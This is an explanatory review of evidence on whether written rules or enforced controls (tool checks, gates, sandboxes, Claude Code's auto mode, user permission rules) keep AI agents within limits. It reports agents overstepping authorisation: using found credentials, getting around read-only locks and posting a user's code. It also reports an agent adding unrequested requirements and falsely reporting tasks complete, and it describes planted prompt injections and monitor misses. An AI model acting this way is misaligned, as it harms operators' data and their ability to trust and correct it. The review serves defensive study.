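In one common test, the agent works on an airline's help desk. *τ-bench* (2024) contains an early version and *τ²-Bench* (2025) a later one. The agent has tools for looking up, changing and cancelling bookings, and its prompt contains the airline's policy. Under one rule, if a customer has already flown any part of a trip, the agent may not cancel it and must pass the customer to a human. The copy of the policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) also includes the warning that "the API does not check these for the agent", so the cancellation tool will cancel any booking the agent names.

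Suppose a customer has flown to Lisbon and now wants to cancel the whole return trip. If the rule is only a sentence in the prompt, the agent has to look up both flights, recognize that the first has departed, apply the rule, and keep applying it while the customer argues. It can fail at any of these steps.

To enforce the rule, a programmer adds a few lines to the cancellation tool:

1. The agent calls the tool with a booking number.
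2. The tool fetches the booking's flights from the database and checks whether any has departed.
3. If one has, the tool changes nothing and returns an error that explains the rule.
4. Otherwise, it cancels the booking.

An agent that tries to cancel against the rule now gets an error, and the booking stays as it was. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks like this one. The system produced a condition called `has_flown_segment` from the airline's sentence, and that condition guards the cancellation tool. The check doesn't make the agent pass the customer to a human, so that part of the sentence is still a written rule.

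### Rules that a fixed check can enforce

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, asked how many of an agent's rules could become checks of this kind. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no rules, and 19 gave only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". Only seven had rules clear enough to verify whether an agent had followed them.

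The researchers chose two of the seven benchmarks, the airline help desk and a voice assistant for cars. They added a third, an assistant for medical records, and had language models write a safety policy for it because it had none. They then reviewed the policies rule by rule and dropped anything that only gave information or that the agent could not control, which left 126 rules.

Fixed checks could enforce 93 of the 126 rules, or 74%. They could enforce 42 of 51 for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant. Language models wrote the medical assistant's policy, and without it the share rises to 86%.

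Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 rules (95%). They validated a tool's inputs, restricted the form of the agent's output, had the software ask the user for confirmation, or showed a fixed message in place of the agent's own. The other five rules, all medical, required software that tracks the order of the agent's actions or where information travels.

The rules that checks couldn't enforce concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation, or judgement. Under one such rule, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues point out that a programmer could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation". But that would turn away a customer who asked for some money back without using that word.

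Hong and colleagues describe the simple checks as low-cost, but that is a software engineer's judgement, and a shop owner who doesn't program would have to hire someone to write them. Even the researchers, who had the technical skill, got stuck on ten of the 34 enforceable medical rules because writing the checks required medical knowledge they didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

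### Why coding agents have fewer enforceable rules

The 74% seems to conflict with Yan's estimate that Claude Code has a matching control for only about 4–16% of the security rules in instruction files. The figures differ mainly because Yan counted only controls that an operator can configure without writing code, while Hong and colleagues assumed that the operator builds the agent's tools and can add code to them.

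The airline's agent also has far fewer ways to act than a coding agent with a command line, which can delete a file in dozens of ways. The airline's agent has 16 tools and can cancel a booking only by calling the cancellation tool, so one check covers every attempt.

How the two studies selected rules probably widens the gap too. Hong and colleagues could analyse only clearly written policies, and they had discarded most benchmarks for lacking such a policy. Yan used the rules that developers had written, including vague ones.

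A small operator can be in either position. If the online shop pays a developer to build an assistant whose only tool looks up an order, the agent cannot change the customer database, so the rule against changing it hardly needs a check. If the owner installs a ready-made coding agent and gives it the database password, most of the shop's rules will have no setting that enforces them.

### Violations and completed tasks

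Hong and colleagues next ran agents on the three benchmarks with and without the checks. The prompt contained the full policy either way. In the runs without checks, the same code silently recorded violations instead of blocking them.

| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
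| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, hostile users | GPT-5 | 62% | – | – |

With the checks on, the violation rate was necessarily zero in every row, because the checks reject any call that breaks one of these rules and the researchers counted no other violations. The experiment measures how often written rules fail, but it does not test whether the checks work.

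The violation rates may be somewhat too high or too low. When an agent couldn't supply information that a check required, such as the customer's ID, the researchers counted the run as a violation. They also couldn't classify 10% of GPT-5's airline runs, so its true rate there could be as high as 30%.

Agents also completed more tasks with the checks in every comparison, which is more surprising because people often expect controls to get in the way. The airline results could be chance, since GPT-4o's improvement was six tasks out of 50, but the gains for the car assistant and the medical assistant are statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message helps, because an agent that would have finished with a forbidden action learns why the tool refused and can try something else.

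This result may not carry over to a sandbox or a badly written permission list. The researchers wrote each check to match one rule exactly, so it was unlikely to block legitimate work.

The medical benchmark also shows that operators can reduce violations by choosing more limited tools, although many remain. When the agent had only two general tools for sending web requests, it broke a rule in 39% of ordinary tasks. With eight single-purpose tools, and still no checks, the rate was 23%. With hostile users, the same change lowered the rate from 78% to 62%.

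### Four coding agents and a gate

Coding agents seem to try forbidden actions less often than the figures for the airline and medical assistants suggest. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) wrote a 278-word rules file and tested it on Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small programming projects with their approval prompts turned off. Dhuri, an independent researcher, published the hypotheses and analysis code before running the test.

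Three of the agents (all but Gemini CLI) also faced four kinds of temptation:

- A service refused a request, but its documentation mentioned an old route marked "do not use".
- The agent's credential didn't work, and a more powerful one was in a file the task didn't require, while the documentation described a destructive administrator command.
- Text planted in the project or in a service's reply told the agent to send its token to another address.
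- A file recommended an invented software package that the task didn't need.

For the first three, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and the service. The gate filtered requests using a fixed list of forbidden ones, without a model. Each rules file included an extra sentence about the relevant boundary.

Agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, and the gate blocked all 11 of their requests. Three of those five runs had no rules file, and two did. All five were among OpenCode's 30 gated runs, while Claude Code and Codex CLI made no attempts in their combined 60.

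Those numbers can't show whether the rules file works as a substitute for the gate, because of a mistake in Dhuri's run script. Dhuri had planned to run the agents both with and without the gate, but the script always put the gate in front of agents that had the rules file or no file. Only agents with a neutral file of similar length ran without the gate. Their forbidden requests reached the simulated service in 7 of 45 runs, and the service refused them in 3 of those 7.

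The samples are also small, with 15 runs per boundary for each version of the file. Zero attempts in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 20%.

One result suggests that a written rule helped. OpenCode found and used a powerful credential in all five runs with no rules file and in four of the five with the neutral file. The rules file told agents never to use a credential they hadn't received for the task. With that file, no found credential reached the service, though in one of the five runs OpenCode tried to use an administrator token and the gate stopped it. Using a found credential is close to what the PocketOS agent did, so the rule may well be worth writing, but five runs are too few to say how reliable it is.

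The rules file also lowered Codex CLI's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7% on programming tasks with no temptations. One rule required a unique key for any operation a program might repeat, such as a payment, so that it couldn't take effect twice. Another required doing exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI required keys even where the task hadn't asked for them, and tests failed because they never sent a key. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete while failing more than half of the hidden tests.

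The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points with the same file. Codex CLI's interpretation was defensible, since the file also included an instruction to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. A badly worded rule can therefore leave the operator with much less working software, and the operator may not notice if the agent reports success.

### Out-of-scope actions when nothing blocks them

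Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much larger test in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's request, and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. They ran each task once with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. They designed the test environment so that the agent could take the out-of-scope action but could also finish the task without it.

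Agents took an out-of-scope action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations and did not correlate with how many tasks the agent completed, so an operator gets no extra protection by picking the agent that finishes the most work. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.1%, against 19.3% with less). In matched tasks, agents acted out of scope in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6% under malicious instructions.

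Zhang and colleagues built every task around a known type of failure and added some pressure towards it, so the 19.2% doesn't predict how often an operator's tasks will go wrong. The agent also often has to infer the limit from the request. In one example, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but hasn't authorised it to post. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply that includes sensitive code. The 19.2% therefore partly measures how often agents guess wrong about unstated limits, which is a different failure from ignoring a clear prohibition.

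Agents that asked the user something before finishing went out of scope in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. This doesn't prove that asking prevents the problem, since some tasks may invite more questions. In 214 of the 313 out-of-scope runs in which the agent contacted the user, it did so only after it had overstepped. An approval step in the software would require the agent to ask before acting.

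### How much a written rule helps

If agents overstep because they guess wrongly about limits, stating the limits should help. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two versions of each prompt, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to do. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds junk, project files and the only copy of a set of production passwords.

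Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code with three different models on 76 such pairs. Removing the stated limit raised the rate of out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1% with one model, from 3.9% to 21.1% with another and from 3.9% to 15.8% with the third. They had picked these scenarios by hand and regard the effect as an upper bound. In a broader set of 500 scenarios that also varied the wording, files and distractions, stating the limit lowered the rate by only about three percentage points in the two models they analysed, a difference small enough that it could be chance. *SNARE* (2026), which builds on the same definition, also says that the wording of permission can trigger or suppress this overreach.

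A rule that names the exact action can work much better. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a language model continue 100 real coding sessions as simulations. In each simulation, the agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. With no rule about such files, three models each got around the protection in 87–94 of the 100 sessions. After Lim and Neo added a CLAUDE.md rule forbidding this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still got around the protection in 13 sessions.

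Without the rule, an agent could reasonably take the lock for a fault, so the high rates aren't necessarily disobedience. The rule removed that excuse, and it was enough for two models. An operator using the third would have had a clear instruction in the right file that still failed about one time in eight.

How often a model goes out of scope also depends on the software around it. Qu and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before continuing. OpenHands still completed slightly more tasks on average.

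*CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that the same written rule can also work differently in two agent systems. Its agents belonged to several online groups and had to keep private information from people who weren't entitled to it, while other participants tried to extract it. The two systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both ran DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and received the same safety instruction. Over 208 scenarios, the violation rate fell from 82.69% to 58.65% on OpenClaw but stayed at 96.15% on Hermes.

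With the instruction, OpenClaw sometimes refused to write private details into a shared file but repeated some of them while explaining its refusal. Hermes sometimes refused at first and gave in after repeated requests. These rates come from deliberate attacks on one model that did badly throughout the benchmark, so they are far higher than a shop should expect. But an operator can't assume that a rule that works well in somebody else's agent will work in their own.

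### A small failure rate over many tasks

A written rule can fail very rarely and still be a poor guard for something the operator can't afford to lose. Suppose the shop's agent breaks an important rule in 0.1% of tasks, which is lower than any of these tests could reliably detect. If the shop gives it 500 tasks a year and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^500 ≈ 0.39

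or about 39%. To bring that chance below 1%, the agent would have to fail in fewer than one task in 50,000.

The owner also has little chance of finding out which rate applies. By a rough statistical rule, the highest plausible failure rate after n tasks without a failure is 3/n. The two models that stopped completely in Lim and Neo's 100 sessions could therefore still fail in up to about 3% of similar ones. To be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 tasks without a failure, which would take six years.

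But failures aren't fully independent. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times with every combination of model and software. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of going out of scope, about 47% of these sets of three would have included at least one such run. Only 24.3% did, so the failures were concentrated in particular tasks. An agent that repeats the same safe job 500 times is therefore less likely to fail than the formula's 39%. If the 500 tasks are all different, each may present a situation the agent handles badly, and 39% is a better estimate.

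### Better models and faulty controls

Models are getting better at following written rules, which is the best argument for relying on them. In the airline test, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the violation rate from 52% to 20% without any change to the rules. Both models are now old. In Dhuri's gated runs, Claude Code and Codex CLI used models from 2026 and made no attempt to cross a boundary. Hong and colleagues' figures therefore probably overstate how often the best current models break rules.

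Newer models still don't all follow written rules reliably, though. Zhang and colleagues also used 2026 models, and even the best combination went out of scope in about a tenth of runs. Kimi K3, also recent, kept breaking a rule that two other models obeyed. An operator who switches to a cheaper model may therefore make every existing written rule less effective.

Enforced controls can also fail, in ways that the zero in Hong and colleagues' results doesn't show. Their check on who may cancel a ticket compares the ticket's owner with a customer ID that the agent supplies, so it would pass if a confused agent copied the owner's ID from the ticket. The tool could avoid this by taking the ID from the customer's login.

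Turning a sentence into code creates more chances for error. The airline's policy lists several grounds on which a customer may cancel, such as having booked within the last 24 hours. A check has to reverse this rule and block the cancellation only when none of the grounds applies. A programmer who gets the reversal wrong will either refuse customers who are entitled to cancel or let everyone cancel. *NOMOS* makes the reversal by a fixed procedure so that it doesn't depend on a model.

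Some controls are weaker than they look. The read-only files in Lim and Neo's test were a real barrier, but the simulated agents often had enough rights to remove the restriction. Dhuri, who was studying security boundaries, accidentally left the API keys of four companies where every agent could read them, and one agent printed all four. The gate couldn't have prevented this, because it only checked requests to the simulated service.

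A mistake in a fixed check is usually easier to find than a weakness in a written rule. If the airline's check has the dates the wrong way round, it will fail every time a customer asks to cancel a partly flown trip, so one test booking will reveal the mistake. An agent with only the written rule might refuse to cancel the test booking but cancel the next partly flown trip.

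## Experiments on making safe set-up easier

In the tests that compared written rules with controls, researchers built the controls, but operators have to set up their own. The final step in the argument is that more operators would do so if it took less work. The closest experiment on this comes from web encryption, where software took over most of a tedious manual job.

### Web encryption by hand and with Certbot

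HTTPS encrypts traffic between a website and its visitors. To offer it, the site's owner needs a certificate, a signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right site. In 2015 the five largest issuers charged an average of $178 a year to cover one site, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). The owner also had to create keys, prove control of the web address and edit the server's configuration, then repeat much of this every year or so.

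Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate issuer that Aas and several co-authors helped found, opened to the public in December 2015. It issues free certificates automatically. Certbot, a companion program from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, requests the certificate and changes the server's settings.

*A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot* (Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment in which 31 computer science students each set up HTTPS twice, once with Certbot and once by hand with a guide. About half started with each method. Students could ask for help by chat, but the researchers counted anyone who needed substantial help with the certificate itself as having failed.

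With Certbot, 28 students (90%) succeeded, compared with 16 (52%) by hand. All 16 who succeeded by hand also succeeded with Certbot, and they took a median of 18 minutes with it and 65 minutes by hand.

Certbot helped inexperienced students most. Of the 24 who had set up five web servers or fewer, 11 succeeded only with Certbot, compared with one of the seven who had set up more.

The students who failed to complete the set-up by hand got stuck on the web server, for example on file permissions, a module that was switched off, or a configuration error that kept the server from starting. Everyone who reached the cryptographic step, creating keys and a certificate request, completed it. An operator who wants to give an agent a read-only database account may have similar trouble, because the grants for schemas and future tables are hard to understand even though the idea is easy.

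Certbot didn't make the finished set-up clearly more secure. Tiefenau and colleagues used a public testing service to grade the servers of the 16 students who succeeded with both methods. All 16 manual set-ups received an A− or better. With Certbot, 13 received an A or A+, but the other three had certificates that didn't match the site's address, so visitors would have seen a warning. Those students had left out the "www" version of the address, which the manual instructions mentioned but Certbot didn't. Because Certbot makes most of the decisions, an oversight in its design can affect anyone who relies on it.

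A smaller study by Bernhard and colleagues, which Tiefenau and colleagues summarise, had mixed results. In its first experiment, four of nine people succeeded with Let's Encrypt and none succeeded by hand. In its second, three of five succeeded with each method. Those samples are too small to outweigh the larger experiment.

The Certbot experiment shows that automation lets more people finish setting up encryption. It didn't test whether automation would lead more people to start, because the researchers paid the students €80, told them to set up encryption and listed the security requirements.

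### Developers who weren't asked for security

The researchers listed those requirements because of earlier experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues, who had students and freelance developers write code to store users' passwords. Tiefenau and colleagues report that the students added no security unless the task explicitly asked for it. Some students said afterwards they would have tried harder for a real company.

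Many participants also didn't know how to store passwords safely. The usual method adds random data to each password and then scrambles the result many times with a function that is hard to reverse. Some participants used MD5, an outdated function, and others used Base64, an encoding that anyone can undo.

Software libraries that do this properly already existed, so having a tool available wasn't enough. Tiefenau and colleagues point out that no highly visible authority told developers which method to use. They suggest a tool like Certbot that would generate safe code in several languages.

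Set-up work can't have been the first obstacle for the students who never thought about security. An operator who writes "never change the customer database" in an instruction file has already thought of the risk, so making the control easier to set up should help that operator more than one whose file doesn't mention security.

### How encryption spread

HTTPS spread quickly after Let's Encrypt opened. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of page visits in Chrome that used HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. In Firefox, the worldwide share rose from below 30% to about 80% in roughly five years, according to ISRG (2025), the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt.

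Let's Encrypt can't have directly caused most of this rise. In 2019 its certificates protected only 3.6% of the new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Page visits are concentrated on large sites, most of which got their certificates elsewhere. In *A Note from our Executive Director*, Aas (2025) acknowledges that the organisation can't claim all the credit.

Several other pressures encouraged sites to encrypt. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) describes a rush to encrypt after the 2013 revelations of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) reports that browsers began marking unencrypted sites as "not secure" and that Google announced a search-ranking advantage for encrypted ones.

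Small operators account for a larger share of sites than of page visits. In Let's Encrypt's first year, about 98% of the domains it covered were outside the million most popular. Aas and colleagues found that most of the sites that adopted Let's Encrypt were new to HTTPS.

Many owners of websites with Let's Encrypt certificates, however, did nothing to get them. By September 2016 three companies (Shopify, OVH and WordPress.com's owner, Automattic) hosted 47% of the domains with these certificates, and all three had announced that they would obtain certificates for their customers. The pattern was the same in the winter of 2018–19, when about half of the internet addresses that requested certificates used Certbot, but those requests covered only 11% of the website names. The control panel cPanel, which many hosting companies install for their customers, accounted for 3% of the addresses and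 49% of the names.

Mirian and colleagues compared hosting companies using scans from August 2017. Among sites ranked between 10,000 and one million in popularity, 45% supported HTTPS. The share was 81% at Cloudflare, which switched HTTPS on automatically and for free, and 24% at GoDaddy, which charged extra for it or left it out of the cheapest plan.

Other hosts fit this pattern less well. OVH also switched HTTPS on automatically for new sites, but only 49% of its smaller sites had it, compared with 51% at Digital Ocean, which left the set-up to its customers. OVH may have hosted many sites created before the default, and Digital Ocean rents bare servers to people who know how to run them. Customers choose their host, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of a default.

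Automation also seems to have reduced upkeep. Let's Encrypt's certificates last only 90 days, partly to push owners to automate renewal, and 2.9% of renewals were late. An earlier study of certificates in general found that renewal lapsed in about 20% of cases, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

Obtaining a certificate didn't always mean using it. When Aertsen and colleagues scanned 25,000 names with valid Let's Encrypt certificates in November 2016, 63% were using them on a public website. Another 11% used a certificate from a different issuer. Some of the rest may have served email or internal systems, so actual use was probably higher. A count of scoped credentials wouldn't show how many were in use either, since an operator can create one and leave the agent running on the old administrator key.

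Encryption has remained less common on private sites, where it is still difficult to set up. Public certificate issuers can't easily certify a private address such as 192.168.0.1 because thousands of networks use the same one. In Chrome on Linux, HTTPS accounts for 84% of all page visits but nearly 97% of visits to public sites. The difficulty of set-up probably explains part of this gap, but private sites also face less risk because an attacker has to be on the same network.

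Thompson and colleagues also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. Many hadn't given any attention to switching to encryption, though it wasn't especially hard for them. Making set-up easier would do little for companies that haven't looked at the problem.

### Standing rules that mostly said "ask"

Tiefenau and colleagues doubted that Certbot's approach would work as well for company firewalls. Almost every website can use the same encryption settings, but an administrator has to decide which traffic a particular company should block. An agent's permissions also depend on what its operator wants, so a tool can make limits easy to apply, but someone still has to choose them.

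In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a very easy way of choosing. In the study, 113 American participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, including 11 that the assigned tasks required and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

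There were three groups:

- **Approval of every action.** These 34 people allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Model-based review.** A model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven out-of-scope ones, to the participant. This group had 44 people.
- **Standing rules.** These 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Software then applied their choices.

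Standing rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to an average of 10.9. But five actions fell outside all four categories and ran automatically, so people's own rules accounted for only about two of the seven prompts avoided. Total time, including setting the rules, wasn't reliably shorter.

The rules also gave weaker protection. After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model-based review, though that difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the required actions through.

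The main reason is that people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule blocks nothing by itself, and when prompted, people approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions. People who were prompted for every action approved only 40% of the same out-of-scope actions.

If the standing-rules group had approved their prompts at that 40% rate, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, roughly the same as the group that was asked to approve every action. The gap therefore came from the extra approvals, and the rules themselves did little harm.

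It is less clear why these people approved so much. Cautious participants may have chosen "never" and so received fewer prompts, which would leave more permissive people answering the rest. This can't be the whole explanation, because the group let 60% of all its out-of-scope actions run, even counting those that "never" blocked. Perhaps people who had already set a rule felt they had dealt with the risk, but this can't be tested with Yan's data.

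Broad categories explain some of the "ask" choices. A rule of "never spend money" would also have blocked the airport ride that the user had requested. In the private-information category, every action was out of scope, so "never" wouldn't have blocked anything the user had requested, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance what the agent would need, so it was reasonable to keep the decision open.

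The difficult part was committing to an answer before seeing the case. Writing a rule can't have been the obstacle, because choosing among three buttons takes seconds.

The study has some limits. Nobody's own money or messages were at risk. Some of the overreach was harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which everyone with an "ask" rule approved. Without that call, the approval rates for the other six actions still differed, at 61% and 32%. Yan also recruited 19 of the 35 people in the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, but the difference was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the participants assigned at random.

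### A model in place of the person

If people approve too much, a vendor can take the decision away from them. Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode, Claude Code's model-based check, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Unless the people who reached 50 prompts were careless to begin with, repeated prompts made them less attentive.

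The 13.6% figure probably isn't a good estimate of how people supervise agents in general, because the testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs and had little to lose. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action blocked about 60% of the overreach. They saw only 18 prompts, knew that supervising the assistant was their job, and read descriptions in ordinary language instead of computer commands. A small operator who can't read shell commands may do much better with prompts like Yan's.

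Anthropic describes auto mode as a series of filters:

1. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder go ahead without a check, as do actions that the user's narrower allow rules cover.
2. A reviewing model gives every other action a quick yes or no, and it errs towards blocking. In Anthropic's early tests this stage alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions.
3. If the first answer is to block, the model looks again and reasons about the case. This lowered wrongful blocks to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreach that got through from about 7% to 17%.
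4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, return the decision to the user.

The reviewing model doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. A separate program scans web pages and files for planted instructions before the agent reads them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model correctly classified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the model might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. An operator can reduce this risk by naming exactly what the agent may delete or overwrite.

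Two checks that detect the same actions can give very different protection, depending on what happens after detection. In Yan's model-based group, the model caught all seven out-of-scope actions and asked the user about each one, but users approved 46% of them. Claude Code's auto mode normally blocks such actions without asking anyone.

### Auto mode as the default

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and Team plans but left it optional on Enterprise plans for the time being. The change didn't replace defaults that users had already set, though those users might be asked once whether to switch. A freelancer who had made bypass mode the default could therefore keep it, much as old storage buckets kept their settings when Amazon changed its defaults.

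The staggered start would let Anthropic test the effect of the new default. It could compare users who received the default in August with similar users whose plans still left auto mode optional, and count how many in each group had auto mode on some weeks later. Anthropic's August announcement came a week before the change, so it couldn't report how many people switched back.

The announcement compared real sessions from May and June, when auto mode was still optional. Anthropic took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and had a model grade the harm in each, with serious harm meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

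This comparison is weaker than the experiment with testers. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the announcement doesn't give what share of sessions the systems flagged in each mode. People who had chosen auto mode may also have given their agents different work. The result is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it could have other explanations.

Outside firms also tested the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response, auto mode missed 7% of those attacks, down from 12%. Trajectory Labs then tried prompt injections against Claude Code in auto mode, and none succeeded. This second result seems to be due mostly to the underlying models, since on average only 0.09% of the attacks worked on them even in bypass mode.

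Anthropic had a commercial reason to make this case. Customers use its products more when agents can work for hours without stopping, and Anthropic said in the same announcement that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It also chose to compare auto mode with people clicking through prompts, rather than with a sandbox or a scoped credential. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

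### Fewer prompts with a sandbox

A sandbox reduces interruptions differently, by letting commands that stay inside its limits run without approval. The user has to consider only requests to go beyond those limits. Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84% in its internal use.

That reduction would cut a session's 50 prompts to eight. The testers' results suggest that people would judge those eight more carefully, although no experiment has tested the two together. Even if the user approved the remaining prompts too readily, the limits would hold unless the user approved a request to widen them.

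The 84% figure comes from staff at Anthropic, which built the sandbox and didn't publish the number of users or the kinds of work involved. A small operator may need to allow more tools and addresses, and may not know which requests are safe. The user also has to turn the sandbox on with the `/sandbox` command.

The web version of Claude Code requires less from the operator. It runs every session in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers and keeps the operator's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. When the agent sends code to GitHub, a separate service checks that the code is going to the permitted branch and only then adds the real credential. This is close to the design that Singapore's guidance for OpenClaw recommends, and the operator doesn't have to build any of it. But it protects only what passes through that service. If the operator gives the agent a database password, the service doesn't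 limit how the agent uses it.

### Turning written rules into checks

Software could build the control from a rule the operator has already written. In the study of instruction files, Yan describes three such tools. ContextCov generates checks from the files that coding agents read. Prose2Policy turns access rules in ordinary language into Rego, a programming language for permission policies. AutoCedar also generates a policy and adds formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that code meets a precise specification.

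A proof can't establish that the specification matches what the operator meant. If a tool translates "never change the customer database" into a ban on deletions only, it could prove that the policy blocks every deletion, but the agent could still overwrite customers' addresses.

Yan measured this kind of error in a related tool, built alongside the study of standing rules. In that tool, a language model reads the name and description of each tool an agent can use and labels what it does, such as sending or deleting. A fixed program then applies the user's rule for that label. On 100 tools that the model hadn't seen during development, its main label agreed with human judgement 90% of the time.

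With a "never" rule for each category, the system failed to block 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. When it sent uncertain cases to the user instead, the share that could run without review fell to 11%, but unnecessary prompts rose to 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-risk tools, so the error rates might be lower on an ordinary collection.

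The labels were also sometimes unstable for difficult tools. Yan had the model classify ten of them ten times each, and five received different action-type labels on different runs. Ten clear tools received the same labels every time. The system also doesn't use the details of each request, so it treats a $5 payment the same as a $5,000 one.

Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. But unlike a model that reviews every action, the system stores each label and reuses it, so a person could check the list once and correct the mistakes. The online shop's owner might only have to read 20 lines instead of learning PostgreSQL's permission system, but would still need to recognise which labels were wrong.

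### What each approach asks of the operator

| Approach | What the operator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Host switches on HTTPS | Nothing | 81% of smaller sites at Cloudflare had it (Mirian and colleagues) |
| Auto mode by default | Nothing at first, then handles occasional blocks | Blocked 89% of dangerous commands (Anthropic) |
| Certbot | Runs a program and answers a few questions | 90% succeeded, against 52% by hand (Tiefenau and colleagues) |
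| Claude Code's sandbox | Turns it on, then allows new tools and addresses | 84% fewer prompts in internal use (Anthropic) |
| Standing rules | Makes four choices, then answers the remaining prompts | 20 points less overreach blocked than with approval of every action (Yan) |
| Approval prompts | Judges every action | 13.6% of dangerous commands refused by testers (Anthropic), about 60% of overreach blocked by non-developers (Yan) |

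These results can't be used to rank the approaches because they measure different things. Cloudflare's 81% is the share of sites that had a protection, auto mode's 89% is a measure of how well a protection worked, and Certbot's 90% comes from people who were instructed to use it.

The approaches that ask nothing of operators reach those who would never have looked for a control. They work best when one setting suits nearly everyone. Hardly any shop owner objects to encryption, so a host can safely turn it on for all of them. A vendor can guess that few people want an agent to delete a live database unprompted, but it can't know that a particular shop wants its agent to read orders and not payroll records.

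For limits like that, the owner has to make at least one decision, and software can do the rest. A single choice seems to work when it is specific and final, as with Supabase's read-only option. Yan's participants also had only a few choices, but most picked the option that left the decision for later.

Yan suggests that an agent's software could learn narrower rules from what people approve. For example, after a user allows several messages to the same person, it could offer to allow all future messages to that person. This would save work and spare people from imagining every case in advance. It could also make mistaken approvals permanent, because people with "ask" rules approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond what they had asked for.
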